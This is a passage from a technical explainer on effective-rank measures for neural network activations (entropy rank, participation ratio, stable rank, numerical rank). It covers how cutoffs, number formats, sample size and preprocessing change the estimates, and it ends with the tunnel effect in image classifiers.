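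The entropy rank lies between 1 and the exact rank, and equals the exact rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Rescaling the matrix or rotating the point cloud doesn't change it. One example is a 4 by 4 matrix whose entries depend on a correlation ρ. Its exact rank is 4 for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but its entropy rank is 4 when ρ is 0, about 3.1 when ρ is 0.5, and about 1.5 when ρ is 0.9.

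Roy and Vetterli also used a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell, about how many coefficients are needed to describe random signals, to interpret entropy rank as the average number of significant dimensions per signal. Their derivation treats the singular values as variances, so for activations it supports taking the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues rather than of the singular values. The usual formula is still a reasonable summary of the spectrum, but Campbell's result doesn't directly justify applying it to activations.

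Garrido and colleagues add a constant, around 10⁻⁷ in single precision, to each share. This keeps the logarithm finite when a singular value is zero and barely changes the result.

**Participation ratio.** This measure uses the covariance eigenvalues λi, which are proportional to σi²:

(Σ λi)² / Σ λi².

Chun and colleagues describe the participation ratio as a soft count and cite uses in neuroscience going back to 2010. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly D. Adding one very small eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises the exact rank to D + 1. Large eigenvalues dominate the ratio because its denominator uses their squares. Chun and colleagues report that when the ratio is 10, for example, the 10 largest components typically explain only 70 to 80% of the variance, so the ratio is much lower than a count of all the directions the layer uses.

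**Stable rank.** This is the total squared spread divided by the squared spread along the longest axis:

(σ1² + … + σd²) / σ1².

*Representations Have Trajectories* (Gowda and Mittal, 2026) credits stable rank to Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin (2007). Gowda and Mittal computed both stable rank and entropy rank at every layer of several thousand small networks during training, because the two respond to different features of a spectrum. Stable rank depends heavily on whether one direction dominates, and entropy rank on how much spread remains in the others.

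Suppose one singular value is 1 and 400 others are 0.01. The stable rank is 1.04, which suggests that the points lie almost on a line. But the entropy rank is 199, because the 400 small values make up 80% of the sum of all the singular values. Gowda and Mittal therefore classed a network's representation as collapsed to a single direction only if both measures were low at the end of training, with a stable rank of at most 1.05 and an entropy rank of at most 1.5.

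These measures always come in the same order:

stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ entropy rank ≤ exact rank.

The first inequality holds because no eigenvalue exceeds λ1, so the sum of the λi² is at most λ1 times the sum of the λi. Replacing the denominator of the participation ratio with this upper bound gives the stable rank. In general, a formula gives a lower result the more weight it puts on the largest directions.

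### One spectrum under every rule

The table compares the rules on a layer with 512 features whose singular values each equal 90% of the one before, σi = 0.9^(i−1). It also shows each rule's count when the first singular value is ten times larger and the other 511 are unchanged. The default cutoff assumes 5,000 inputs and single precision.

| Rule | Original spectrum | σ1 ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
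| Stable rank | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Participation ratio | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| 99% variance count | 22 | 8 |
| Entropy rank | 25.8 | 9.3 |
| Srank (99% of the sum) | 44 | 38 |
| Numerical rank, tolerance 0.001 | 66 | 44 |
| Numerical rank, NumPy and PyTorch default | 71 | 49 |

All seven numbers in the middle column are correct counts of the directions this layer uses. The largest is 13 times the smallest, a bigger gap than many of the differences between layers that researchers want to explain.

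In this example, srank is exactly twice the 99% variance count, because the variance count uses the squares of the singular values. Each singular value is 0.9 times the one before it, so each square is 0.81 times the one before it, and the squares reach 99% of their total in half as many directions. Two papers could therefore report 22 and 44 for the same layer, both citing a 99% threshold. Kim and colleagues' threshold of 95% of the variance would give 15.

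Numerical rank is high because every direction above the cutoff adds one to the count. The 66th direction counts as much as the first, although the first has nearly 900,000 times its variance. Directions 23 to 66 make up two thirds of the count but hold less than 1% of the variance. Whether this equal weighting is a fault depends on what the count is used for. A low-variance direction may separate two classes, as in the earlier example of the long thin cloud, and then a measure that gives it almost no weight is misleading.

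The count also stays the same when singular values change without crossing the cutoff. If the first 66 singular values all became equal to 1, the numerical rank at tolerance 0.001 would still be 66, but the participation ratio would rise from 9.5 to about 66. The stable rank and the entropy rank would also rise to about 66. These smooth measures can rise when a layer spreads its activations more evenly over the directions it already has, whereas the count rises only when more directions are above the cutoff.

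Every number falls in the right-hand column, even though one direction has grown and the others are unchanged, because these measures are relative and the other directions are now smaller compared with σ1 or the total. Stable rank and the participation ratio fall nearly to 1, while srank, which gives faint directions more weight, falls only from 44 to 38. Feature rank would not change, because its cutoff does not depend on σ1. If σi / √n follows the original spectrum, it is 44 before and after. A low relative rank can therefore mean either that most directions are weak or that one is unusually strong, and the simplest way to tell is to look at the spectrum.

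The counts these rules produce often rise and fall together, even though their values differ. Moalla and colleagues tracked five measures (entropy rank, the 99% variance count, srank, feature rank and the PyTorch default) as programs learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Within a training run, the average correlations between pairs of measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. A researcher who only wants to know whether rank is falling during training will often reach the same conclusion with any of the five, but the less correlated measures can disagree.

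The strongest correlations were between entropy rank and the 99% variance count, and between feature rank and the PyTorch default. Moalla and colleagues describe these pairs as relative and absolute measures, but that cannot fully explain the correlations, because the PyTorch default is also relative. A more likely explanation is that feature rank and the PyTorch default both compare each singular value with a low cutoff, whereas entropy rank and the variance count use each value's share of the total. Srank correlated more strongly with entropy rank and the variance count in some of the robot experiments, and with feature rank and the PyTorch default in the others and in the Atari games. This would make sense because srank also uses shares of a total but doesn't square the singular values, so it still gives considerable weight to directions with small ones.

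## How the cutoff changes the rank estimate

Lowering the tolerance t raises the numerical rank by the number of singular values between the old cutoff and the new one. If there are none, the rank stays the same. If the singular values decrease gradually, almost any change in t changes the rank.

### Two spectra and two rates of growth

Take first the geometric spectrum of the last section, where each singular value is a fixed fraction r of the one before, so σi = r^(i−1). Direction i counts if r^(i−1) > t. Taking logarithms gives

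i − 1 < log(1/t) / log(1/r),

and the count is the right-hand side, rounded up if it is not a whole number. It grows with log(1/t), so each tenfold cut in the tolerance adds about the same number of directions. For r = 0.9 that number is about 22.

Now suppose that σi = 1/i. Direction i counts if 1/i is greater than the tolerance t, so the count is about 1/t. Lowering t from 0.0316 to 0.001 raises the count from 31 to 999, or to the width of the layer if that is smaller. The table shows both spectra for a layer with 512 features.

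| Tolerance | σi = 0.9^(i−1) | σi = 1/i |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 9 |
| 0.0316 | 33 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 66 | 512 |
| 2.2 × 10⁻¹² | 255 | 512 |

The choice of tolerance can reverse a comparison between layers. At a tolerance of 0.0316, the geometric layer has slightly more directions above the cutoff than the other layer, but at 0.001 it has about an eighth as many. Both results are correct, because the geometric layer has more strong directions while the other has a much longer tail of weak ones.

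### The same tolerance on covariances and activations

Because covariance eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred activations, an eigenvalue exceeds t times the largest one exactly when

σi > √t · σ1.

The best-known use of numerical rank alongside probes is in the tunnel-effect paper, where Masarczyk and colleagues count the singular values of a layer's covariance matrix that exceed 0.001 times the largest. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) states the same rule with eigenvalues, which equal the singular values for a covariance matrix. A tolerance of 0.001 on the covariance matrix is equivalent to √0.001 ≈ 0.0316 on the activations.

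It is easy to apply the 0.001 cutoff directly to the activation matrix by mistake, because the tunnel-effect paper refers to singular values and writes the largest one as σ1. Doing so counts directions with as little as a millionth of the largest variance, instead of a thousandth. This doubles the count from 33 to 66 on the 0.9^(i−1) spectrum and raises it from 31 to the full width of the layer on the 1/i spectrum.

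Two papers with the same first author can also use different cutoffs. *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025) measures rank with PyTorch's default cutoff. Its main figures show the rank of the logits, the class scores a network produces just before the softmax. For a network trained normally on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reports a rank of 99. This can't be compared with the ranks in the tunnel-effect paper, which come from a different matrix and a different cutoff.

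*Unpacking Softmax* gives a real example of a moving cutoff, in networks trained at a high softmax temperature (the logits are divided by a large constant before the softmax). In a simple network trained on CIFAR-10, only the largest singular value grew much at first, and the numerical rank of the activations fell sharply. The other directions need not have shrunk, because the cutoff rises with the largest singular value, as it did in the earlier spectrum whose first singular value grew tenfold.

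The same paper uses a theorem about exact rank to explain why gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, also lose rank. The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of two matrices, one of which holds the previous layer's activations, and the exact rank of a product cannot exceed that of either factor. The numerical rank of a product, however, can exceed that of both factors. At a tolerance of 0.001, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0.0005) and (0.0005, 1) each have numerical rank 1, but their product has two equal entries of 0.0005, so its numerical rank is 2. The researchers were therefore right to check the claim by measurement, and they found that the numerical ranks of activations and gradients fell together.

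### Library defaults in 32 and 64 bits

The default tolerance in NumPy and PyTorch, max(n, d) × ε, depends on the number format, because ε is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic but 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit arithmetic. For 10,000 inputs and 512 features, the tolerances are

- 10,000 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0012 in 32 bits, and
- 10,000 × 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹² in 64 bits.

On the 0.9^(i−1) spectrum the counts are 64 and 255. The 191 extra directions together hold about a millionth of the variance.

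The number format of the calculation sets ε, regardless of the data's precision. NumPy takes ε from the data type of the singular values, and JAX, another Python library for numerical computing, takes it from the precision of the input matrix. If a researcher converts 32-bit activations to 64 bits before computing the singular values, the tolerance falls by a factor of about 540 million, although the conversion adds no information. The rank estimate would then be 512, which is worse than 255, because the original 32-bit rounding errors spread over all the remaining directions at roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹ of σ1, far above the 64-bit tolerance.

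The factor max(n, d) also makes the rank estimate depend on sample size. If the shape of the spectrum stays the same, doubling the sample from 5,000 to 10,000 inputs lowers the 32-bit count from 71 to 64 because the tolerance doubles. At about 8.4 million rows, which is easy to reach when every token of a text collection is a row, the 32-bit tolerance equals 1 and the cutoff equals the largest singular value. No singular value exceeds that cutoff, so the function returns a rank of zero.

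Leaving the factor out causes the opposite error. In the 2012 discussion *Matrix rank default tolerance*, the NumPy developer Matthew Brett tested an earlier default of σ1 × ε on random 40 × 10 matrices whose first column he had replaced with the sum of the second and third. The correct rank was 9, but the function returned 10 in about 8% of cases.

Calling the same function on the covariance matrix gives a count of 47 for the 0.9^(i−1) spectrum, compared with 64 for the activation matrix itself. The covariance matrix is 512 × 512, so the 32-bit tolerance is 512 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.00006. The equivalent tolerance on the activations is the square root of this, 0.0078.

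### Rounding noise in 16-bit activations

Large networks often run in 16-bit formats to save memory and time. Software that computes singular values usually works in 32 or 64 bits, so the researcher converts the stored activations first. The converted values still contain the 16-bit rounding errors.

Suppose that a layer with 512 features has activations of exact rank 10 on 10,000 inputs, with ten equal singular values. The common 16-bit format float16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, so rounding changes a number of typical size a by about 0.0002a. If these errors behave like independent noise with standard deviation s, random matrix theory puts their singular values between roughly

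s(√n − √d) and s(√n + √d),

which is 77s to 123s here. The ten real directions share the total squared size of the table, n × d × a², so each has a singular value of √(nd/10) × a ≈ 716a. The rounding errors therefore fill the other 502 directions at between 0.00002 and 0.00003 of σ1.

The 32-bit default tolerance of 0.0012 gives a rank of 10, which is correct. The 64-bit default of 2.2 × 10⁻¹² gives 512, so calculating in higher precision makes the matrix appear to have full rank.

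The 32-bit default can also count rounding noise toward the rank. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps 8 significant bits, so its rounding errors are eight times as large as float16's. These errors still fall below the cutoff with 10,000 inputs, but with 1,000 inputs the default tolerance drops to 0.00012 of σ1. The singular values of the noise directions then range from about 0.00006 to 0.00037 of σ1, so most of them are counted.

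The assumption that rounding errors act like independent noise has firm support for stochastic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. *Stochastic Rounding Implicitly Regularizes Tall-and-Thin Matrices* (Dexter, Boutsikas and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a matrix has many more rows than columns, its stochastically rounded version has full column rank with high probability, even if the original did not. The proof relies on the errors not concentrating in a few directions. *Stochastic Rounding Increases Small Singular Values* (Ma, Yu and Drineas, 2026) extends the result to matrices whose numbers of rows and columns stay in a fixed proportion, and shows that the rounding increases whole clusters of small singular values, not only the smallest.

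These theorems don't cover ordinary storage, which rounds each number to the nearest available value. If two columns are identical, rounding to nearest changes both in the same way, so they stay identical and the matrix stays rank-deficient, whereas stochastic rounding would give them different errors. Activations that are exactly zero, which are common in many networks, pick up no error. For most other real-valued activations, independent noise is a reasonable approximation of the rounding error.

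### What sweeps over the cutoff found

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tried several cutoffs on GPT-2, an early language model whose layers have 768 features. For each layer, they found the 768 by 768 matrix T that best turns the layer's centred activations into those of the next layer. They then counted the singular values of T above each cutoff, set as a fraction of the largest. This count measures how many directions the fitted map transmits strongly, not how many directions the activations occupy. For example, a layer that copied its input would have a map with 768 equal singular values, however unevenly the activations were spread over their directions.

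The test covered eight cutoffs from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹. The estimated rank stayed around 763 at every cutoff for layers 0 and 1, but for layer 3 it fell from 507 at the lowest cutoff to 64 at the highest. Layers 3 to 10 were all sensitive to the cutoff, with a standard deviation across cutoffs of more than 20% of the mean.

The figures for layer 3 closely match a geometric spectrum. If each singular value were 96.43% of the one before, the formula above would give exactly 64 at a tolerance of 0.1 and 507 at 10⁻⁸. At the paper's default of 10⁻⁵, it would give 317, compared with 323 for this layer in the main results. Fu and colleagues recommend a tolerance between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻², to avoid numerical noise below that range and heavy filtering above it. Within that range, the count for this geometric spectrum would still fall from 444 to 127 as the tolerance increases.

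Layer 3 has fewer directions than layers 0 and 1 at every cutoff tested, but the size of the difference depends on the cutoff. Layer 3 has about two-thirds as many directions at a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ and a twelfth as many at 0.1.

Other choices in the same study also changed the counts. The main results used 2,000 text sequences, while the sweep used 500. In the main results, the counts for layers 0 and 1 are 683 and 740, and the average over all twelve layers is 561, compared with 392 in the sweep at the default tolerance. In a separate comparison of ways to fit T, adding a penalty on large entries raised the count from 43.9 to 86.8.

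The cutoff hardly mattered in *Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026). Bathula and Joshi trained image classifiers on data with some deliberately wrong labels and measured the rank of a table of gradients, in which each row showed how one training example would change the last layer's weights. They normally discarded eigenvalues of 10⁻¹² or less, but also tested tolerances from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁸ relative to the largest eigenvalue. Across four combinations of network and dataset, with five training runs each, the rank changed by at most about three parts in a million.

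Gaps in the spectrum probably explain why the count is stable for some layers. The maps of layers 0 and 1 in GPT-2 have almost no singular values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹, so the count stays stable wherever in that range the cutoff lies. The singular values of layer 3 are spread throughout the range, so each step of the cutoff changes the count.

A gap could also explain the gradient result, but the result doesn't prove that a gap exists, because Bathula and Joshi measured entropy rank instead of a count. Entropy rank weights each eigenvalue by its share of the total, and the eigenvalues they discarded had almost no share. The 0.9^(i−1) spectrum has no gaps, yet raising the eigenvalue tolerance from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁸ changes its entropy rank by less than one part in a million, while the count falls from 153 to 88. A stable entropy rank is therefore no reason to trust a count on the same matrix.

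### Agreement between measures during training

The different values that rules and cutoffs give for the rank would matter less if they led to the same conclusions. The most detailed evidence on this point is the correlations that Moalla and colleagues reported, which ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 on average. They come from programs trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. The researchers computed three different correlation coefficients within each run. They left out a few runs that had collapsed from the start, because a rank that never changes has no meaningful correlation with other measures.

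The correlations describe one layer over time. They don't show whether two measures would put a network's layers in the same order, because layers may have spectra of different shapes, like the two in the table above.

The averages may also partly reflect the large eventual fall in rank in many of the runs, which nearly any measure would show. With an average of 0.51, the measures could still disagree considerably about smaller changes.

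Rank measures without a cutoff can agree closely in other settings. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) used rank to predict when more labelled examples stop improving a classifier. The correlation with the outcome was 0.591 for entropy rank and 0.592 for stable rank, although the two formulas treat weak directions very differently.

### Cutoffs based on noise

Most of the cutoffs so far are conventions. Statistics offers a principled one if the data consist of a low-rank matrix X plus noise,

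A = X + sZ,

where the entries of Z are independent with variance 1 and s is the noise level. When A has more rows than columns, the noise alone produces singular values up to about s(√n + √d), a limit known as the bulk edge. An obvious rule is to count everything above it.

Matan Gavish and David Donoho showed that a higher cutoff is better for recovering X. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013), they considered estimates of X that keep the singular values of A above a cutoff and set the rest to zero. With β = d/n, the cutoff with the lowest squared error, for large matrices, is λ(β) × √n × s, where

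λ(β) = √( 2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1)) ).

For a square matrix this gives 4/√3 ≈ 2.31, compared with a bulk edge of 2.

The square case shows where the number comes from. Measure singular values in units of √n × s. In a large matrix, a true singular value x greater than 1 appears in the data as y = x + 1/x, because noise inflates it. Noise also tilts the estimated directions, so that the cosines between the true and estimated directions on the two sides of the matrix multiply to 1 − 1/x². Dropping the component costs a squared error of x². Keeping it costs

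x² + y² − 2xy(1 − 1/x²).

Keeping is better when y < 2x(1 − 1/x²). Substituting y = x + 1/x reduces this to x² > 3. A true value of √3 appears in the data as √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3, so the cutoff is 4/√3.

True values between 1 and √3 stand out from the noise, but their estimated directions are so inaccurate that including them makes the reconstruction worse. The threshold is optimal for removing noise, but it can undercount the real directions.

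For 10,000 inputs and 512 features, the cutoff is about 151s and the bulk edge is about 123s. In the earlier example of ten equal directions stored in float16, the cutoff corresponds to a tolerance of 0.00004. It removes all the rounding noise and keeps all ten real directions, and it doesn't depend on whether the calculation uses 32 or 64 bits.

The method requires a known noise level and independent noise of equal strength in every entry. The later *ScreeNOT* (Donoho, Gavish and Romanov, 2020) relaxes some of these conditions by allowing noise that is correlated across rows or columns, even if the pattern of correlation is unknown. In large samples, it typically finds the cutoff with the lowest possible error for the given dataset. It still assumes that the singular values of the noise converge to a distribution with a bounded range.

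Yang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Smooth Hard-Thresholding for Singular Values with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimate*, instead give every possible rank a score and choose the lowest. A common rule in image processing discards components until their total squared size matches the expected noise. They object that a low-rank approximation fitted to noisy data always absorbs some of the noise, which makes the discarded part a biased guide to the noise level. They base their score on a standard formula for estimating error without knowing the true matrix. The formula fails for a sharp cutoff, because a tiny change in the data can switch a component on or off, so they derive the score from a smooth version of the cutoff. They assume independent Gaussian noise of known variance and warn that the scores become unreliable when two singular values are nearly equal.

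Activations probably do not fit any of these models well. A trained network normally gives the same activations for the same input, so rounding is often the only literal noise in the table. A researcher can treat other variation as noise, such as differences between photographs of the same kind of object, but that variation is unlikely to be independent across features. The spectrum also may not divide into a few strong directions and a compact mass of weak ones. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025), which studies weights instead of activations, cites earlier work by Martin and Mahoney showing that the spectra of larger networks depart from the standard noise shape and often have heavy tails. A heavy-tailed spectrum may have no clear edge at which to place the cutoff.

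Noise-based cutoffs also don't show whether a direction matters to the network, since a direction can be far above the rounding noise and still have no effect on the output. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* measures test accuracy while varying the number of singular values kept in a layer's weights. A similar test on activations would set all coordinates below the cutoff to zero and measure how much the network's predictions change. The resulting cutoff would depend on the task, but it would show that the discarded directions have little effect on the network's predictions for that task.

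## How the sample and the preprocessing change the rank estimate

Even with the same formula, tolerance and number format, a layer's estimated rank can depend on how the researcher selects and prepares the inputs and features in the activation matrix.

### The limit set by a small sample

Exact rank cannot exceed the smaller of n and d, so 50 photographs give a rank of at most 50, however many directions the layer uses. For example, the layer with singular values 0.9^(i−1) has a numerical rank of 66 at a tolerance of 0.001, but the estimate from 50 inputs would be at most 50. Centring lowers the limit to 49, because centred rows add up to zero, so the last row is determined by the others. The other measures have the same limit, because none can exceed the exact rank.

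Gulcehre and colleagues define srank only for matrices with at least as many inputs as features. With that many inputs, the rank can reach the full width of the layer, but the estimate can still be far too low.

### Why small samples lower the participation ratio

Chun and colleagues worked out the size of this error for the participation ratio. They treat the activation matrix as a random sample of P inputs and Q neurons from a much larger table, whose participation ratio is γ. Suppose that the rows of that table have similar lengths, that its columns do too, and that P, Q and γ are all large. The usual estimate, which they call naive, then satisfies on average

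1/γ_naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

The 1/P term arises because the usual formula compares each input with itself. For uncentred activation vectors h1, …, hP, the participation ratio equals

(Σ |hi|²)² / Σ (hi · hj)².

Here |hi| is the length of hi, and the dot product hi · hj multiplies matching features and adds up the results. The lower sum runs over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. If every vector has length one, the top is P². On the bottom, the P self-pairs contribute 1 each, and the other P(P − 1) pairs contribute some average amount c. In an enormous sample the self-pairs hardly matter, so the ratio is 1/c, and c must equal 1/γ. In a small sample they make up much of the lower sum and pull the ratio down:

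1/γ_naive = 1/P + (1 − 1/P)/γ.

A matching argument about pairs of neurons gives the 1/Q term.

Suppose the true participation ratio is 200 and the matrix has 500 inputs. If the matrix includes every neuron in the layer, only the inputs are a sample, so the 1/Q term drops out and the estimate is 1/(1/500 + 1/200), or about 143. If the matrix instead holds 768 neurons sampled from a larger population, as in a brain recording, adding 1/768 to the denominator lowers the estimate to about 120.

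The error is larger for layers that use more directions, so small samples also shrink the differences between the layers' estimated ranks. The table shows the estimates for two fully observed layers.

| Inputs | True value 20 | True value 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 40 |
| 500 | 19 | 143 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 192 |

With 50 inputs, a tenfold difference in rank looks less than threefold. To estimate a layer's rank to within 5%, a researcher needs a number of inputs about 19 times the true rank.

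### Correcting the bias

Chun and colleagues correct the estimate by leaving out terms that pair an input with itself. They average |hi|²|hj|² over pairs of different inputs, average (hi · hj)² over the same pairs, and divide the first average by the second. When the neurons are also a sample, they leave out terms that pair a neuron with itself too. Centring adds terms that involve up to four different inputs, so the method needs at least four. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not unbiased. Unlike the naive estimate, the corrected one can exceed the number of inputs.

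The first test of the method used artificial data with 50 true dimensions and added noise. For 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the formula above gives a naive estimate of about 29 even without noise. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of both the number of inputs and the number of neurons.

Chun and colleagues used Meta's language model Llama 3 and 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English and Kazakh. Each row of the matrix held the 4,096 features of a sentence's last token. They measured each language separately, averaged the results, and repeated the measurement on random subsets of the sentences. Correcting for sampled neurons made almost no difference, as expected when the matrix includes the whole layer. Correcting only for sampled inputs worked as well as the full method.

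With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the naive estimate was far too low at every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and fell after them. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers. The formula explains both results. With 48 inputs, true values of 50 and 100 would give naive estimates of about 24 and 32, which keeps their order but makes a doubling look like an increase of a third.

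### How many inputs are enough, and which ones

The correction applies only to the participation ratio. For entropy rank, Garrido and colleagues tested how many images they needed. With 2,048-output networks, 10,000 images were enough to reach more than 95% of the final rank for two different training methods. They used 25,600 images in the main study. Entropy rank settled more slowly than numerical rank, which changes only when a singular value crosses the cutoff.

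The rank estimate depends on the kind of input as well as the number of inputs. When Garrido and colleagues ran ImageNet-trained networks on other image collections, entropy rank fell by around 50%, while numerical rank barely changed. They suggest that some features are rarer in the new images. The singular values for those features would shrink, which lowers entropy rank, but would stay above the cutoff and still count in full toward numerical rank. Whether the new images appear to use fewer directions therefore depends on the measure.

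### Centring

Leaving the data uncentred inflates the first singular value, as in the earlier example of the four points, which can greatly change the rank. For example, a centred cloud with equal variance in 200 directions has a participation ratio of 200. If we shift the cloud along one of those directions until the squared distance from the origin to its mean equals its total variance, the uncentred participation ratio is about 4. The first singular value is then about 14 times each of the others, so the numerical rank is 1 at a tolerance of 0.1 but still 200 at 0.001.

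This matters most for activations that are never negative, which many networks produce, because such a feature has a mean above zero unless it is always zero.

The activations can also be centred in two ways, which generally give different dimensionalities. Subtracting each neuron's mean over the inputs gives what Chun and colleagues call task dimensionality, and subtracting each input's mean over the neurons gives neuron dimensionality. They recommend the first for studying how a network represents a set of inputs, and the covariance matrix uses the same centring.

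### Before or after the ReLU

Many layers end with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers can record the activations before or after it. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk and colleagues recorded them after the ReLU, and note in an appendix that the rank before it was consistently "substantially lower".

Taking weighted sums and adding a constant to each can raise the exact rank by at most one, however wide the layer is. The ReLU does not have this limit, because it sets negative values to zero, which can move points off the line or plane they shared. For example, suppose the inputs are x = −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a layer has two features, x and −x. Before the ReLU, the four points lie on one line and have rank 1. Afterwards they are (0, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0), which lie on two perpendicular axes and have rank 2.

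Adding features with different constants bends the line in more places. With enough inputs, 512 features of the form ReLU(x − b), each with its own b, can turn a line into a set of points with exact rank 512. Features with similar constants are nearly identical, so the points would vary little along most of the new directions, and the numerical rank at a loose tolerance would rise less than the exact rank.

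The softmax can raise rank in the same way. Masarczyk and colleagues generated random matrices of rank 1 to 5 and multiplied them by larger and larger constants. The rank after the softmax rose with the constant, while the rank before the softmax stayed the same. They also proved that class scores of rank 2 can produce softmax outputs of full rank for any number of classes. They point out that some theoretical studies found very low ranks by measuring before a ReLU, which can restore full rank.

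A ReLU can also lower rank. If a unit's weighted sum is negative for every input, its column contains only zeros and adds no direction. Gulcehre and colleagues link the very low ranks of some game-playing networks late in training to large numbers of these dead units. When they trained networks on two Atari games with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU, the final srank was about 67 higher on average. The tanh and ReLU networks were trained separately, so this difference also includes any effect of the function on learning.

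### Flattening, pooling and choosing features

Pooling the channels of an image network, as Alain and Bengio did, discards where something appears in the image. Flattening them instead keeps the value at every position as a separate feature, so two photographs of the same object in different places can differ in many directions.

The choice between flattening and pooling can change whether the maximum possible rank rises or falls with depth. ResNet-18, adapted for the small CIFAR images, has 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions in its first stage and 512 channels of 4 by 4 positions in its last. The number of features therefore falls from 65,536 to 8,192 with flattening but rises from 64 to 512 with pooling. A rank that rises with depth after pooling may reflect the growing number of channels, and a rank that falls with depth after flattening may partly reflect the shrinking grids.

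Flattened layers are often too large to analyse whole. Masarczyk and colleagues kept at most 10,000 features of each. This limits the exact rank to 10,000 but hardly affects the participation ratio if the features are chosen at random. By Chun and colleagues' formula, sampling 10,000 neurons lowers a true participation ratio of 200 only to about 196, whereas sampling 256 lowers it to about 112. Taking the first 10,000 features instead could distort the estimate much more, because if the software stores one channel after another, as PyTorch does, they would cover only about ten of the 64 channels in the first stage of ResNet-18.

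### Tokens and very large activations

For language models, using every token as a row gives a large matrix from a few texts. But tokens in the same text share a subject and a style, so 10,000 tokens from 20 texts are not 10,000 independent inputs. The sampling formula assumes independence and would therefore underestimate the error.

A few very long vectors can also distort the estimate. In the example with 500 inputs and a true value of 200, the naive participation ratio falls from 143 to about 18 if five of the vectors are ten times as long as the rest but point in equally varied directions. This happens because the self-pairs of those five inputs dominate the sum in the denominator. For rows of unequal length, Chun and colleagues replace 1/P with 1/(Pψ), where ψ is the effective fraction of inputs with large activations. Here ψ is about 4%, so the 500 inputs count as only about 20. Leaving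 out the self-pairs brings the estimate back to about 200.

The correction doesn't help if the long vectors all point the same way. In most language models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a marker that opens every text has the same vector each time. If the texts are 100 tokens long, this vector fills 1% of the rows. If it is also ten times as long as the others, it lowers a participation ratio of 200 to about 4. Centring makes almost no difference, because subtracting the mean removes only a hundredth of the vector from each row. The low value is correct for a table that includes the marker, but a researcher who wants to describe the ordinary tokens should drop the marker's rows, which restores the ratio to 200.

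A single very large feature has a similar effect, since relative measures fall when σ1 grows. If we multiply one of 512 independent features with equal variance by 100, the participation ratio falls from 512 to 1.1. The numerical rank falls to 1 at a tolerance of 0.0316 but stays at 512 at 0.001. Standardising the features undoes the change, but it also enlarges features that hardly vary, including any that are mostly rounding error, so it can make the rank estimate too high.

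### Comparisons that survive these choices

The safest comparison is between layers of one network, or between stages of its training, using the same procedure throughout. If every layer uses the same inputs, the 1/P term adds the same amount to each layer's 1/γ, which shrinks the differences between the rank estimates but keeps their order. The order can still change if only some layers have outliers, or if the layers differ greatly in width.

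Comparing different networks also requires measuring at the same point in each network. Marouani, Bartosh and Naesseth (2026), in *Contrastive Latent Representation Learning with Denoising Score Matching*, trained image networks by their own method and by an established one, SimCLR. They computed entropy rank on 10,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, without rescaling the vectors. In the main part of the network, the ranks were nearly equal, at 332 and 336 out of a possible 512. In the outputs of the projector, a small extra network used only during training, the ranks were 229 for the new method and 96 for SimCLR, out of a possible 256. Measuring only the projector would show a large difference between the methods that is absent from the part of the network people use after training.

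Comparing ranks from different papers requires checking the whole procedure as well as the formula. Within a single study, repeating the measurement with half of the inputs is a simple check on the sample size. In the example with a true value of 200, 250 inputs give about 111 and 500 give about 143, so the estimate still depends on the sample size. The formula then allows a rough correction, since 2/143 − 1/111 is about 1/200, the reciprocal of the true value.

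## Probe accuracy and rank measured layer by layer

Masarczyk and colleagues measured probe accuracy and numerical rank at every layer of several image classifiers. They found that probe accuracy levels off well before the last layer, while rank keeps falling, and named this pattern the tunnel effect. The early layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, the tunnel, compress the activations and add little accuracy.

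### The tunnel effect

The experiments used a plain fully connected network, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, which has skip connections that add a block's input to its output. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which is larger than CIFAR-10 and also has ten classes. At each layer, Masarczyk and colleagues fitted a probe and measured the numerical rank of the covariance matrix at a tolerance of 0.001. They defined the start of the tunnel as the first layer where the probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, and also tried 98%.

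| Network | Training data | Tunnel starts (95%) | Tunnel starts (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

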